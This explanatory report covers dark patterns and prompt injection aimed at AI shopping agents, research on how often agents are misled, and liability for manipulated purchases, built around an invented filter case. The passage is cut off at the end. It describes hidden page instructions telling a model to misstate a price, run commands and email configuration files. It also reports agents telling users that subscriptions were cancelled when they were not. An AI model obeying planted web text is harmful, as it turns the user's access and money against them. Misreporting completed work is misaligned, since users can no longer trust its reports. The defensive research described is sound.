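# Dark patterns aimed at AI shopping agents and who answers for manipulated purchases

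## How AI agents buy, and who takes part in a purchase

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to search for goods, compare them and place orders for a user, the person whose money it spends. Lawyers also use "agent" for a person or company that acts for another. Here, that is a "legal agent", and "the agent" always means the software. Sellers have long designed web pages to steer human visitors, and they can do the same to agents. When an agent buys something its user did not want, whoever handles the complaint has to decide whether the design was manipulative, whether it caused the purchase, whether the order binds the user, and who bears the loss.

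Agents complete few purchases so far. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same period a year earlier, and it covers only one processor. People use AI to look at products much more often than to buy them. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. AI tools sent over 150% more visits to retail sites than the year before, according to early figures from the software company Adobe in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).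 Presumably humans still made most of the purchases that followed those visits.

### From instruction to order

A purchase starts with an instruction, which may be one sentence or may include conditions such as a price ceiling or a list of things never to buy. The user's recorded instructions, including any limits, are called the mandate. Some agents also have an autonomy setting, which lets the user choose which purchases the agent must ask about before ordering. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* describes products ranging from assistants that present options for the user's approval to agents that act alone within preset terms, for example by buying a pair of sneakers if the price drops below $150.

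The agent then has to read what is for sale, and one way is to look at the page. In OpenAI's published design for its computer-using agent, each round begins with a screenshot sent to the model. The model reasons about the next step using this screenshot and earlier ones, then clicks, scrolls or types. The rounds continue until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user. It asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as entering login details. An agent of this type sees roughly what a person would see, so it has to scroll to find a button further down the page.

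Other agents read the code the browser uses to draw the page, or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that lists each button, link and form field by role and label. Browsers also supply this outline to screen-reading software for blind people. How an agent reads a page matters for manipulation because, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?*, an agent that reads code can take in content that is hidden from human users, off the screen or visually played down.

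With a direct data connection, the agent doesn't need the shop's web pages. The shop runs a server that offers a set of functions (search the catalogue, add to basket, check out), and the agent calls them and gets structured data back. Many shops and agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared this approach with clicking through web pages. The study gave agents using 2025 models 91 tasks in four simulated shops with a total of 4,421 offers. Agents that clicked through pages, reading the accessibility tree, took an average of 291 seconds per task, compared with 62 for agents that called the shops' functions. On the tasks of filling a basket and checking out, the page-clicking agents scored 0.77 and the others 0.92, where 1 is perfect. These differences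 in speed and reliability give both sellers and agent developers a reason to prefer direct connections, although clicking through pages works on any shop, with no effort on the shop's part.

After reading the offers, the agent compares them with the instruction and picks one. It often picks badly even when no one interferes. Wahba reports that in the autumn of 2026 the card network Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood preferences or failed to ask the right questions. In the simulated shops of Steiner and colleagues, finding the cheapest valid offer was among the hardest tasks, and no method of connecting agents to the shops averaged above 0.68 on it. A wrong purchase alone is therefore weak evidence that a seller manipulated the agent.

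Next comes the basket. On a web page the agent fills it as a person would, by clicking and typing, and a box that the seller ticked in advance stays ticked unless the agent unticks it. Over a direct connection the seller's own system builds the basket. Stripe's *Integrate the Agentic Commerce Protocol* sets out the exchange for one open standard, which lets applications such as ChatGPT check out with sellers:

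1. The agent asks the seller to open a checkout.
2. The seller's system generates a basket and sends back its current state.
3. The agent shows the user the total and the choices still open, such as delivery.
4. The agent passes on the user's selections, and the seller's system returns the new state.
5. Once the user expresses an intent to pay, the agent creates a payment token, a stand-in for the card details that is set to one seller and one amount, and sends it over.
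6. The seller takes the payment and confirms the order.

Here the equivalent of a pre-ticked box would be a basket that comes back with an extra item. But the agent also has the full total before it pays, and could compare it with the user's limit.

Some AI agents leave the final step of a purchase to the buyer. Shopify's developer guide *Carts and checkout for agents* describes how an agent can either complete an eligible checkout itself or, when the purchase needs review, send the buyer to the merchant's checkout page with the details already filled in. A human then sees the last screen before payment, whereas an agent that completes the checkout itself may do so without a human seeing any screen.

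### What the seller controls

A seller influences an AI agent through the material the agent reads, not through the user's instruction or the training of the model that compares offers. The extent of that influence depends on how the agent reads. An agent that works from screenshots sees the same page as human visitors, so any attempt to mislead it must be mostly visible to them too. If the agent reads the page's code, the seller can add text that human visitors don't see. When the agent connects directly to a shop, there may be no human version of the offer to compare with. In the arrangement Steiner and colleagues describe, each shop defines its own functions, the names of their settings and the format of the results.

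A seller can also tell AI agents from human visitors. Kang and colleagues logged visits to a test website by six agents, humans and older crawling programs, then trained a simple classifier on connection details, timing, and mouse and keyboard behaviour. The classifier told all of them apart with 100% accuracy, though it was much less reliable when it used only a visitor's first three requests. Kang and colleagues propose the technique as a protection against unwanted copying of content, but a seller could also use it to show one page to agents and another to people. Some websites already serve misleading content to bots that they detect.

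On a marketplace, a platform where other businesses sell, the seller writes the listing. The marketplace decides what a listing may contain and runs the rest of the site, which usually includes the search results and the checkout.

### The parties

Besides the user, a purchase can involve a seller, a marketplace, an agent developer (the company that offers the agent to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model) and one or more payment providers. The Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that Google, Shopify, Walmart, Amazon and others developed, divides the work slightly differently, into four roles. A "platform", such as a shopping agent, acts for the user. A "business" offers the goods and is typically the merchant of record, which means it keeps the financial liability for the transaction. A "credential provider", such as Google Wallet or Apple Pay, holds the user's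 card details and address and issues payment tokens. A "payment service provider", such as Stripe or PayPal, processes the payment for the business. Marketplaces have no separate role, and a marketplace and the seller behind a listing could each fit the description of the "business". Being the merchant of record does not by itself determine who is responsible to the user under consumer law.

One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon is a seller and a marketplace, and it is building its own agents while blocking those of other companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other brands' websites, and in those sales Amazon is the agent developer and another company is the seller. OpenAI offers an agent and, since November 2026, a Wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and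 Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. A role can also pass from one company to another during an order. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini assistant, PYMNTS reports, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. A user who later complains about an item in that basket would first have to work out which company's agent added it.

Some platforms charge merchants a commission on sales that an agent completes, according to Total Retail. Meta's Muse agent is free to use, and the company is counting on transaction fees from online checkouts to cover the cost of running it, Landymore writes. A developer on such terms earns money only when its agent completes a purchase, so the company acting for the user has a stake in the sale. That doesn't show that any developer has tuned an agent to buy too readily.

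### Dark patterns and the human reader

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that adds a subscription to a hurried buyer's order unless they untick it.

The definition refers to people, as does most of the law. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that consumer protection law as a whole assumes a human shopper. Rules against false advertising protect people from deceptive claims, and disclosure rules put information where people will see it. European Union and British law judge a seller's conduct by its effect on an "average consumer", who is also a person. The assumption was reasonable as long as the person paying was also the one looking at the page.

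When an agent shops, the user pays but may never see the listing, and the agent that reads it has no money to lose. Bartholomew and Becher worry mainly that dominant retail platforms will build agents that favour the platforms' own goods, but their point about the missing human reader also applies to a seller's page. The lack of a human reader affects honest sellers too. Lawyers Adam Maarec and Meegan Brooks, writing in Total Retail, find it unclear whether a retailer that discloses its cancellation and return terms to an agent has met its duty to disclose them to the customer. It also makes possible what can be called a machine-directed pattern, a design that influences the agent but that a human visitor would not notice or be moved by.

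### The filter case

The purchase that follows is an invention, and no real company stands behind it.

A user tells an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner filter for at most $40, with no subscription. The agent finds the filter listed at $34 on a marketplace. The listing has a pre-ticked box for a plan that supplies further filters at $29 a month. The page also contains a false statement, invisible to humans, that the filter will not fit unless the buyer takes the plan. The agent orders both, and the user pays $63 on the first day. Further charges of $29 follow on day 30 and day 60. The user notices on day 75, having paid $87 for the plan on top of $34 for the filter. The agent developer earns a commission on the sale.

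The filter alone would have met both of the user's conditions, but the order broke both because it cost $23 more than the limit and included a subscription. Unless somebody cancels the subscription, the next $29 is due on day 90. Any human visitor could have seen the box and unticked it. Only a reader that takes in more than the visible page could have found the line about the fit, so an agent working purely from screenshots would have seen the box and missed the line.

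## Telling manipulation from ordinary selling

Everything on a seller's page is there to sell something, so a design isn't manipulative merely because it influenced a purchase. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, doesn't count multiple product photographs or an offer of returns as dark patterns. Such features encourage people to buy, but they don't subvert the buyer's decision for the shop's benefit. A complaints handler has to apply the same distinction to a page that perhaps only software has read. Published lists of dark patterns are the natural place to start, although most describe designs that work on people.

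### The main lists and what they sort by

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, though he now uses "deceptive design", according to *Theorizing Deception* (2024). He also collected examples. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how easily such designs mislead AI agents, describes the collection as a "Hall of Shame". Brignull's list is sorted by trick. In "bait and switch", the user sets out to do one thing and something else happens. "Confirmshaming" words the refusal so that the user feels bad about choosing it. These names make a complaint easy to describe but don't explain why a design works.

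Later lists sort by strategy. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues condensed Brignull's types into nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action, as Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*. Mathur and colleagues used seven similar categories and added five questions that anyone can ask about a design:

- Does it put a heavier burden on one choice than on another?
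- Does it hide its own effect from the user?
- Does it create a false belief, whether by a misstatement or an omission?
- Does it obscure or delay information the user needs?
- Does it restrict the available choices?

The questions also apply to designs that nobody has named yet, and most of them concern the page more than the reader's psychology. This makes them more useful than the category names for patterns aimed at machines.

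*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) provides the most complete list, merging ten earlier lists by academics and regulators into 64 types on three levels. The top two levels name strategies that don't depend on a particular technology, while the lowest describes specific designs in specific settings, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns* (2025). "Sneaking", a top-level strategy, can therefore describe an extra item in a basket that a seller's system returns over a direct data connection, with no screen involved.

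Regulators have their own lists. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published one with seven families, similar to the academic ones. A staff report that year from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, grouped designs mostly by harm, with categories for those that create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorised charges or undermine privacy choices. Sorting by harm suits agent purchases because an unauthorised charge costs the user the same whether the user or the agent clicked. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and which is not yet law, would add a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A leaked draft listed ten, including free trials that turn into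 paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

Matching a pattern on one of these lists does little to show that a design is unlawful, unless the list is a blacklist with legal force. Dickinson points out that the term "dark pattern" covers everything from annoyance to fraud. He cites a 2020 study that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, but the study counted any interface that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. That definition is much broader than the legal standard for deception, so the figure doesn't show how many of the apps broke the law.

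### What each family relies on

Sneaking adds a cost or a product without clear consent. With people it relies on limited attention and on the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. It can work on an agent without exploiting any psychological weakness, because a default takes effect unless the agent checks for it and changes it. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test shop that put an unrequested warranty in the basket with every product, so an agent that checked out without removing the warranty bought it. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) describe the same failure in *DECEPTICON*, a test of agents on 700 web tasks, where an agent neither removed a donation nor mentioned it in its written reasoning.

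Interface interference makes one option easier to notice or understand than another. How much of this reaches an agent depends on how it reads the page. A large, bright button stands out in a screenshot, but in the accessibility tree it is one labelled button among several. Confusing wording is still there in any format. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, one agent was asked whether it opposed not allowing the site to share personal data. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive in its reasoning and worked out what it meant, then chose the answer that shared the data.

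But a dark pattern that confuses an agent too much can fail to manipulate it. Ersoy and colleagues changed the code and appearance of a subscription pop-up, for instance by replacing the text on its buttons with pictures of text. After some of these changes, three agents that had fallen for the original pop-up did so less often, but they also completed fewer tasks, probably because they could no longer tell what the buttons did.

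Obstruction makes an action harder than it needs to be, as when a subscription takes one click to start and several pages to cancel. It relies on people giving up. An agent doesn't lose patience, but its developer may limit the number of steps it can take, and obstacles can derail it in ways that people would find odd. Ersoy and colleagues saw weaker agents stall or repeat the same steps when they met pop-ups, while stronger ones got past them quickly even when that meant falling for the pattern. One agent that read code without screenshots clicked on things behind open pop-ups, which a person can't do. It clicked a "donate now" button that it had ignored without the pop-ups.

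In forced action, the seller requires an unwanted step, such as opening an account, before the user can get something they want. A person complies to finish the purchase, and an agent may comply because it was told to finish. If the step really is compulsory, it is an ordinary condition of sale, and an agent whose mandate forbids it should stop or ask the user. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, the step was always avoidable, and the manipulation was making it look compulsory. An agent can act on that false impression as easily as a person can.

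Urgency and social proof can influence software, although they seem the dark patterns least likely to do so. Countdown timers play on the fear of missing out, and messages about how many people are viewing an item play on the wish to do as others do, but both also make factual claims that an agent can treat as evidence. Cuvin and colleagues told an agent to buy the best air fryer and showed it a pop-up warning that one model would soon be gone. With a small reasoning allowance, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With a much larger allowance, it closed the pop-up again but later reasoned that the promotion might point to a worthwhile product, and bought the advertised model. In another task, two air fryers cost the same, and an agent chose the one that the shop presented as nearly half price.

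These were 2025 models, and newer ones differ widely. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) covers nine models, of which only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. So emotional pressure may well not affect an agent, but the same designs also rely on false beliefs, defaults and missed details, which can. *Don't Click That* (2026) begins to adapt the lists accordingly by including a category for overlays that imitate the next step of the task. Such overlays would catch any reader trying to complete the task.

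### Patterns that exist only for machines

Hidden text is the simplest dark pattern aimed at machines, and it predates AI agents. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white text on a white background to early attempts to fool search engines. It works because many programs that extract a page's text ignore the styling that hides it from people. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested his own AI system on an imitation council page about bin collections. The page contained six planted instructions, most of them invisible to people, and four reached the model with nothing to distinguish them from real information such as the collection days. A human visitor would have seen that the service cost £52, but the model also received an instruction to tell the user it was free.

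Saxton's page is also an example of prompt injection, which means placing text or images where an AI system will read them so that it treats them as instructions. An AI model processes the user's request and the page's content together and doesn't always distinguish between them. The planted text can be visible to people. For example, an instruction to AI systems in the middle of a product review would look odd to a human reader but have no other effect. It may also be unclear whether a customer, a competitor or the seller under another name wrote the review.

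A seller could in principle also alter a product photograph so that people notice no difference but a model describes or ranks the product differently. Researchers have shown that a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. Altered photographs matter most for agents that work from screenshots, because screenshots don't capture hidden text.

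Sellers also publish structured data, which is a set of labelled fields, such as price, stock and ratings, that software reads directly. A false value there can contradict the visible page, for example by giving a lower price than the shop charges. Finally, a seller that detects agents can send them a different page, so anyone who later checks a complaint by opening the link in an ordinary browser will see nothing wrong.

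Ersoy and colleagues wrote that prompt injection was still barely documented outside research, whereas dark patterns were everywhere. Reports of prompt injection outside research have since begun to appear. In June 2026, *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026) warned marketers and buyers about hidden instructions that influence which vendors AI assistants recommend. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Neither report shows how often ordinary shops do anything similar.

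### Where optimisation ends

Much honest content is meant only for machines. Structured data, image descriptions and labels in the accessibility tree reach software without appearing on the screen, and agents work better when sellers fill them in properly. When a shop doesn't post a price, chatbots tend to give a confident number anyway, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). A seller that publishes its real prices in a form software can read therefore helps the agent. So does a seller that rewrites a vague description to say which vacuum cleaners a filter fits, even if its only motive is to appear in more AI recommendations. A complaints handler needs a criterion that allows all of this but still catches false or concealed signals. There are three obvious candidates.

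Falsity is the most familiar test. A false discount or stock level is wrong whether a person or an agent reads it, and checking it doesn't require a theory of how agents work. But much manipulation contains no false statement. A pre-ticked box makes no claim, and an instruction to an AI system to choose one product over the others is neither true nor false. A test based on falsity alone would therefore miss the crudest form of prompt injection.

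The criterion of concealment from the user would catch the separate page for agents, and also the planted command if it was hidden. True but flattering text that only agents see is a harder case. Suppose a seller puts an accurate account of a favourable product test in a part of the page that people never see. If the visible page mentions the same test, the hidden copy adds almost nothing. If it doesn't, the user can't check the claim, but the agent has still received a true and relevant fact, much as it would from structured data. I would judge such text by how it affects the agent's comparison of products. One accurate paragraph informs the comparison, but repeating it fifty times distorts it, as does leaving out a serious fault that the same test found.

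That reasoning already relies on the third candidate test, impairment of the agent's function. Under this test, a design is manipulative if it makes the agent less able to do what the user asked. The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted a rule along these lines. The test covers false facts, planted commands, altered images and pre-ticked boxes without needing a separate rule for each, but it also covers designs that aren't manipulative. Buttons made from pictures of text impaired several agents in the study by Ersoy and colleagues, and many shops use such buttons simply because they like how they look. A shop that blocks agents altogether would also meet the test, even though it doesn't manipulate anyone into buying anything.

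Cuvin and colleagues exclude poor design by requiring intent to deceive or manipulate. That works for a definition, but a user can rarely prove intent, and designs can mislead without it. In Dickinson's example, a test finds that swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons increases sign-ups to a mailing list. A designer who looks only at the numbers may keep the change without realising that it works by confusing people. A shop that keeps whichever version of a page sells most could confuse agents in the same way without anyone planning it.

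A better limit is whether the effect favours the seller. A badly built page causes errors of every kind, including lost sales, while a manipulative one steers the agent towards something that benefits the seller and that the user did not ask for. On balance, impairment in the seller's favour is the best available test. A false claim about something that matters to the purchase will normally meet it. Concealment is better treated as evidence of manipulation, because a seller with an honest reason for showing a claim only to machines should be able to give it.

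### Fraud and intrusion

Some conduct goes beyond manipulative selling and may be fraud. Dickinson notes that under US law, fraud requires intent to deceive, while a practice need only be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to be unlawfully deceptive. A seller that knowingly lies to an agent to get the user's money may therefore have committed fraud even if it delivered a real product. The cryptocurrency pages that Zscaler found look like a clearer case, since their hidden text was there to extract payments.

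Intrusion goes beyond influencing the choice of product. Saxton's test page included instructions for the AI system to run a command and to email configuration files to an outside address. An agent that obeyed would be using the access its user had given it against that user. Computer misuse laws generally prohibit unauthorised access, but a court might have to decide whether a person gains access by putting text on a public page that the agent opens in the course of its work. For a complaint about an unwanted purchase, the practical test is whether the page only influenced what the agent bought or made it do something unrelated to shopping.

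### Classifying the filter case

The pre-ticked box is a form of sneaking that every major list of dark patterns would recognise. It is one-sided, because accepting the plan requires no action and refusing it requires a click. Nothing about the box is false or hidden, but it impairs an agent whose mandate forbids subscriptions, because it creates one unless the agent notices the box and clears it. The seller gains $29 a month. The seller can reply that the box was in plain view and that a competent agent would have unticked it. That is a serious argument about responsibility, but the box still counts as sneaking, and a human shopper in a hurry could have made the same mistake.

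The invisible line about the fit is a machine-directed pattern that meets all three criteria. It is false, the user could not see it, and it made two parts of the user's request seem incompatible, namely buying a filter for this vacuum cleaner and taking no subscription. An agent that believed the line could reasonably conclude that it had to drop one of them. The line isn't clearly prompt injection, because it states a supposed fact and gives no command. It is closer to forced action, though the requirement is made up. If the statement had been true, hiding it would have been wrong for a different reason, because human buyers would have needed to know it too.

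Whether the line is also fraud depends on what the seller knew. Old text does survive in web page code, so the line could conceivably be a compatibility note left over from another product. That explanation is less convincing when the text promotes a subscription. If the marketplace keeps earlier versions of the listing, they should show when the line appeared and whether the plan was already on sale.

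## Testing whether a design changed what the agent bought

A manipulative design doesn't necessarily cause the purchase that follows it. Agents make mistakes on honest pages too, so the agent in the filter case might have signed up for the plan even if the seller had offered it fairly. The test is to compare what the agent does with and without the design. Researchers have done this on hundreds of test pages, and a complaints handler can do it for a single order. The published results help to judge whether a complaint is plausible, but they can't settle it, because the rates vary greatly with the agent, the model, the page and the user's instructions.

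### What the 2025 experiments found

In the first large experiments, dark patterns often worked on AI agents. There had been a reasonable case for expecting agents to resist many of them, since the colour of a button or an emotional advertisement should matter less to software than to people. Cuvin and colleagues had six agents attempt each of 700 tasks ten times. They generated 600 of the tasks themselves, making one version of each page with a dark pattern and a control version without, and used archived copies of real websites for the other 100. On the generated pages, the dark pattern worked in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent. On the control pages, the unwanted outcome never occurred and the agents completed almost every task, so the difficulty of the tasks can't explain the failures. The researchers also recruited 200 people, without warning them about dark patterns, and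 the patterns worked on them 31% of the time.

The gap between people and agents depends on the type of pattern. Social proof misled people in 18% of attempts and agents in 60% to 94%. Sneaking, which includes the filter seller's pre-ticked box, misled agents in 50% to 86% of attempts and people in 55%, the highest rate for people of any type. These figures give little support to a seller's argument that any careful human shopper would have unticked the box.

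Ersoy and colleagues found a lower average, 41%, when they ran six agents on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. All six agents used the same model, GPT-4o, but their rates ranged from 12% to 72%, so the software that prepares the page for the model and carries out its actions evidently matters a great deal. A low rate didn't necessarily mean that an agent was cautious. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which one of the weaker agents avoided the pattern but also failed its task. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or had never reached the step where the pattern could have affected it.

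That probably explains part of why Cuvin and colleagues found larger models easier to manipulate. Dark patterns worked on the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL 39% of the time and on the largest 74% of the time, but the largest also completed more than three times as many tasks. More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not on OpenAI's o3.

Ersoy and colleagues also tested two, three or four patterns at once. Agents completed fewer tasks, and some patterns that had never worked alone now did. One agent, Skyvern, avoided a pop-up when it appeared alone but gave in to it, and to two others, when all three appeared together. The filter page has two manipulative features, so testing each one separately could miss an effect they have only together.

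Other designs influence which of several acceptable products an agent picks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a mock shop in which researchers randomly vary the listings and measure how the agent's choices change. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that agents in that study reacted differently to sponsored labels than to platform endorsements.

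Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the wordings looked equally strong, because with each one the model chose the product carrying it at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% for the weakest to 21.4% for the strongest. Most of the models tested were older ones, including GPT-4o.

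### What changes with newer models

Newer models have replaced those tested in 2025, and their results differ in important ways. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with one product that best met the user's request. Agents attempted each task three times on a neutral site and three times on a site with eight kinds of commercial steering, including sponsored placement and preselected extras. The steering changed only the order, prominence and timing of facts about the products, and added no false information. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones. These figures aren't estimates for real shops, because the researchers applied all eight kinds of steering at once and never to promote the best product.

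The researchers also tested each kind of steering separately on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning. On the neutral site, it bought the best product in 60 of 60 runs. Sponsored placement cut that to 38, preselected extras and upgrades to 54, and messages about scarcity and popularity only to 59. The expectation that agents would resist emotional pressure therefore seems much more accurate for this model than for the models of 2025. But the model still tends to settle for the first acceptable offer. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, the same model set to high reasoning found the best one in 90% of neutral runs. In 50 steered runs, it never found the best product and always stopped on the first of 88 result pages.

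More capable models also resisted better, contrary to the earlier finding. With all eight kinds of steering on, more reasoning raised how often GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase in the general shop from 52% to 90%. The two results can both be right, because a model that can barely operate a shop misses some manipulative designs by accident, a somewhat more capable one reaches them and is steered, and an even more capable one may notice them.

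Preselected options remain effective when the user has expressed no preference. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a simulated grocery shop. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. Without steering, they picked the target product about half the time. When the shop preselected it, they kept it in 92% of choices with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning. When a label instead said that customers were most satisfied with the product, they chose it 96% and 98% of the time, respectively. The agents had only been told to select what they preferred, so accepting the default left the user no worse off and broke no instruction.

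Some newer agents use decision models, which choose among the available actions and give each a probability without writing out any reasoning. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, ran three such models through a version of the same shop, 600 times each. The models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices, compared with 47% to 49% in the control condition. They are fast and cheap, at about six seconds and a tenth of a cent per run, so developers have a commercial reason to use them.

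Preselection had a much weaker effect when the user had ruled out extras. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings and purchases, changing one page feature at a time. Each agent was told to buy nothing the user hadn't requested. A preselected extra led to an unwanted purchase in 11.3% of the bookings where the user didn't want it, compared with none on the control page. Li and colleagues recorded a similar rate for preselected extras, with six failures in 60. The models and page layouts differ between the studies, but the instruction probably explains much of the gap between 11% and 92%. The filter user said "no subscription", so that purchase is closer to the 11% case, and a clear mandate like this is valuable in a dispute.

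Liu also planted product reviews that addressed AI assistants directly. Reviews that told the agent to book a particular, more expensive option raised bookings of that option from 12% to 33%, but reviews that told it to add an extra worked only 6% of the time. The line in the filter listing gives no command, and an agent that refuses commands from a web page might still believe a false product specification. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

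### Defences that researchers have tested

Warning the agent helps a little. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, which made the patterns 12% less effective on average. Ersoy and colleagues tried increasingly detailed warnings in two test scenarios. Even with step-by-step directions for avoiding the specific pattern on the page, agents still fell for it 43% of the time. Lack of awareness is only part of the problem, since some agents recognised the pattern and went along with it anyway.

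A second model that inspects the page works better. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, it cut the effectiveness of dark patterns by 29% on average. *Don't Click That* describes a checker trained to approve or block each click before the agent makes it. For one small agent, it reduced deceived attempts from 23.5% to 1.5% and raised completed tasks from 43.5% to 58%. A weaker checker stopped the deception entirely, but the agent then completed only 35.5% of its tasks because the checker also blocked too many legitimate clicks.

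Li and colleagues changed the procedure the agent follows. Their software has the model write down the user's requirements before it starts browsing. It also gives the model a tool to check, before paying, whether it has searched enough and resolved any missing facts. On the steered general shop, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, made the best purchase 67% of the time with this procedure, up from 12%. Giving it the same advice only as a prompt raised the rate to 30%. The procedure took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary one and barely helped a weaker open model.

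Filtering the page has limits too. Liu removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields before giving the pages to two models, and their overall success rose by only four or five percentage points. A simple program with fixed rules met every requirement in the test using the same pages. It had the advantage of being written for the way the test phrased its requirements, but some checks are easy to write for real shops as well. A rule that compared the basket total with the user's limit would have stopped the filter order. Whether the developer had a duty to build such a rule affects the developer's own liability, but doesn't change how the page influenced the agent the user actually had.

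### The records a rerun needs

Testing a disputed purchase means running the same agent on the same page with the same instructions. Four records make that possible: the page as the agent received it, the log of the agent's actions, the mandate, and the software's version and settings.

The record should contain what the agent received, not just a link to the listing, because the seller may have changed the page since or may show agents a different one. If the agent works from screenshots, the record should include them. If it reads code or the accessibility tree, the record needs the text that reached the model, since the agent's software may have dropped part of the page first. If the agent connects directly to the seller's system, the record needs the data that system returned. Cuvin and colleagues archived the code, styling and scripts of real pages because dark patterns on live sites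 change or disappear.

Ersoy and colleagues built a logging tool that is a good model for recording an agent's actions. It stores each click, scroll and keystroke, the element affected, the page address and the time since the previous action, along with a video of the session. Such a log would show whether the filter agent ever touched the pre-ticked box. Because the tool records the browser from outside, it can't show what the model received, so resolving a dispute also requires the developer's records.

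An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence when it mentions the design. If the filter agent wrote that the plan was necessary for the filter to fit, the hidden line almost certainly influenced it. Reasoning that doesn't mention the design proves much less, as the unmentioned donation in the tests by Cuvin and colleagues showed. The agent's report to the user is even weaker evidence. In Liu's tests of subscription cancellations, agents failed to cancel in 440 runs where the site obstructed them, and in 184 of those they told the user that the subscription was cancelled. The seller's order record should take priority over the agent's account of what it ordered. Decision models leave no reasoning to read, but a developer could log the probability they gave to each option, which would show how close the choice was.

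A test has to give the agent the mandate in the user's exact words. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of two equally important preferences, the agent's choice usually followed whichever came first, so a complaints handler who types in a tidier version of the request may be testing a different purchase. The agent's settings matter as much. In the grocery experiment, high reasoning lowered the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%. Li and colleagues report the reasoning level for each model they tested, the exact dated version of most models, and the release of the browsing software. A developer's log for a disputed order should contain the same details.

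### Rerunning the filter purchase

Suppose the developer and the marketplace have kept everything. A tester builds three versions of the filter page. The first is the original, with both the ticked box and the hidden line. The second keeps the ticked box but leaves out the line. The third leaves out the line and offers the plan through an unticked box. If the third version didn't offer the plan at all, nobody could take it and the comparison would be meaningless.

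The agent then shops on each copy 50 times, starting fresh each time, with the user's original mandate and a test payment card. One run would prove little, because a model can act differently on identical input. The tester randomizes the order of runs across the three copies, so that a change in the model or its servers during the test affects them equally. The tester also decides beforehand that an order including the plan counts as taking it, and that a run ending without an order counts as not taking it.

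The tester should also keep the filter in the same position on the page as in the original purchase, because models tend to favour whichever option comes first, as Buecheler and colleagues confirmed. If the tester can't establish that position, they should vary the filter's position in the same way across all three versions.

The results here are invented, like the case:

| Version of the page | Runs in which the agent took the plan | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
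|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ticked box and hidden line | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 83% |
| Ticked box only | 21 of 50 | 42% | 29% to 56% |
| Neither | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the results reasonably well. To compare two versions, the tester needs an interval for the difference between them. If the rates are p and q, with n runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval is

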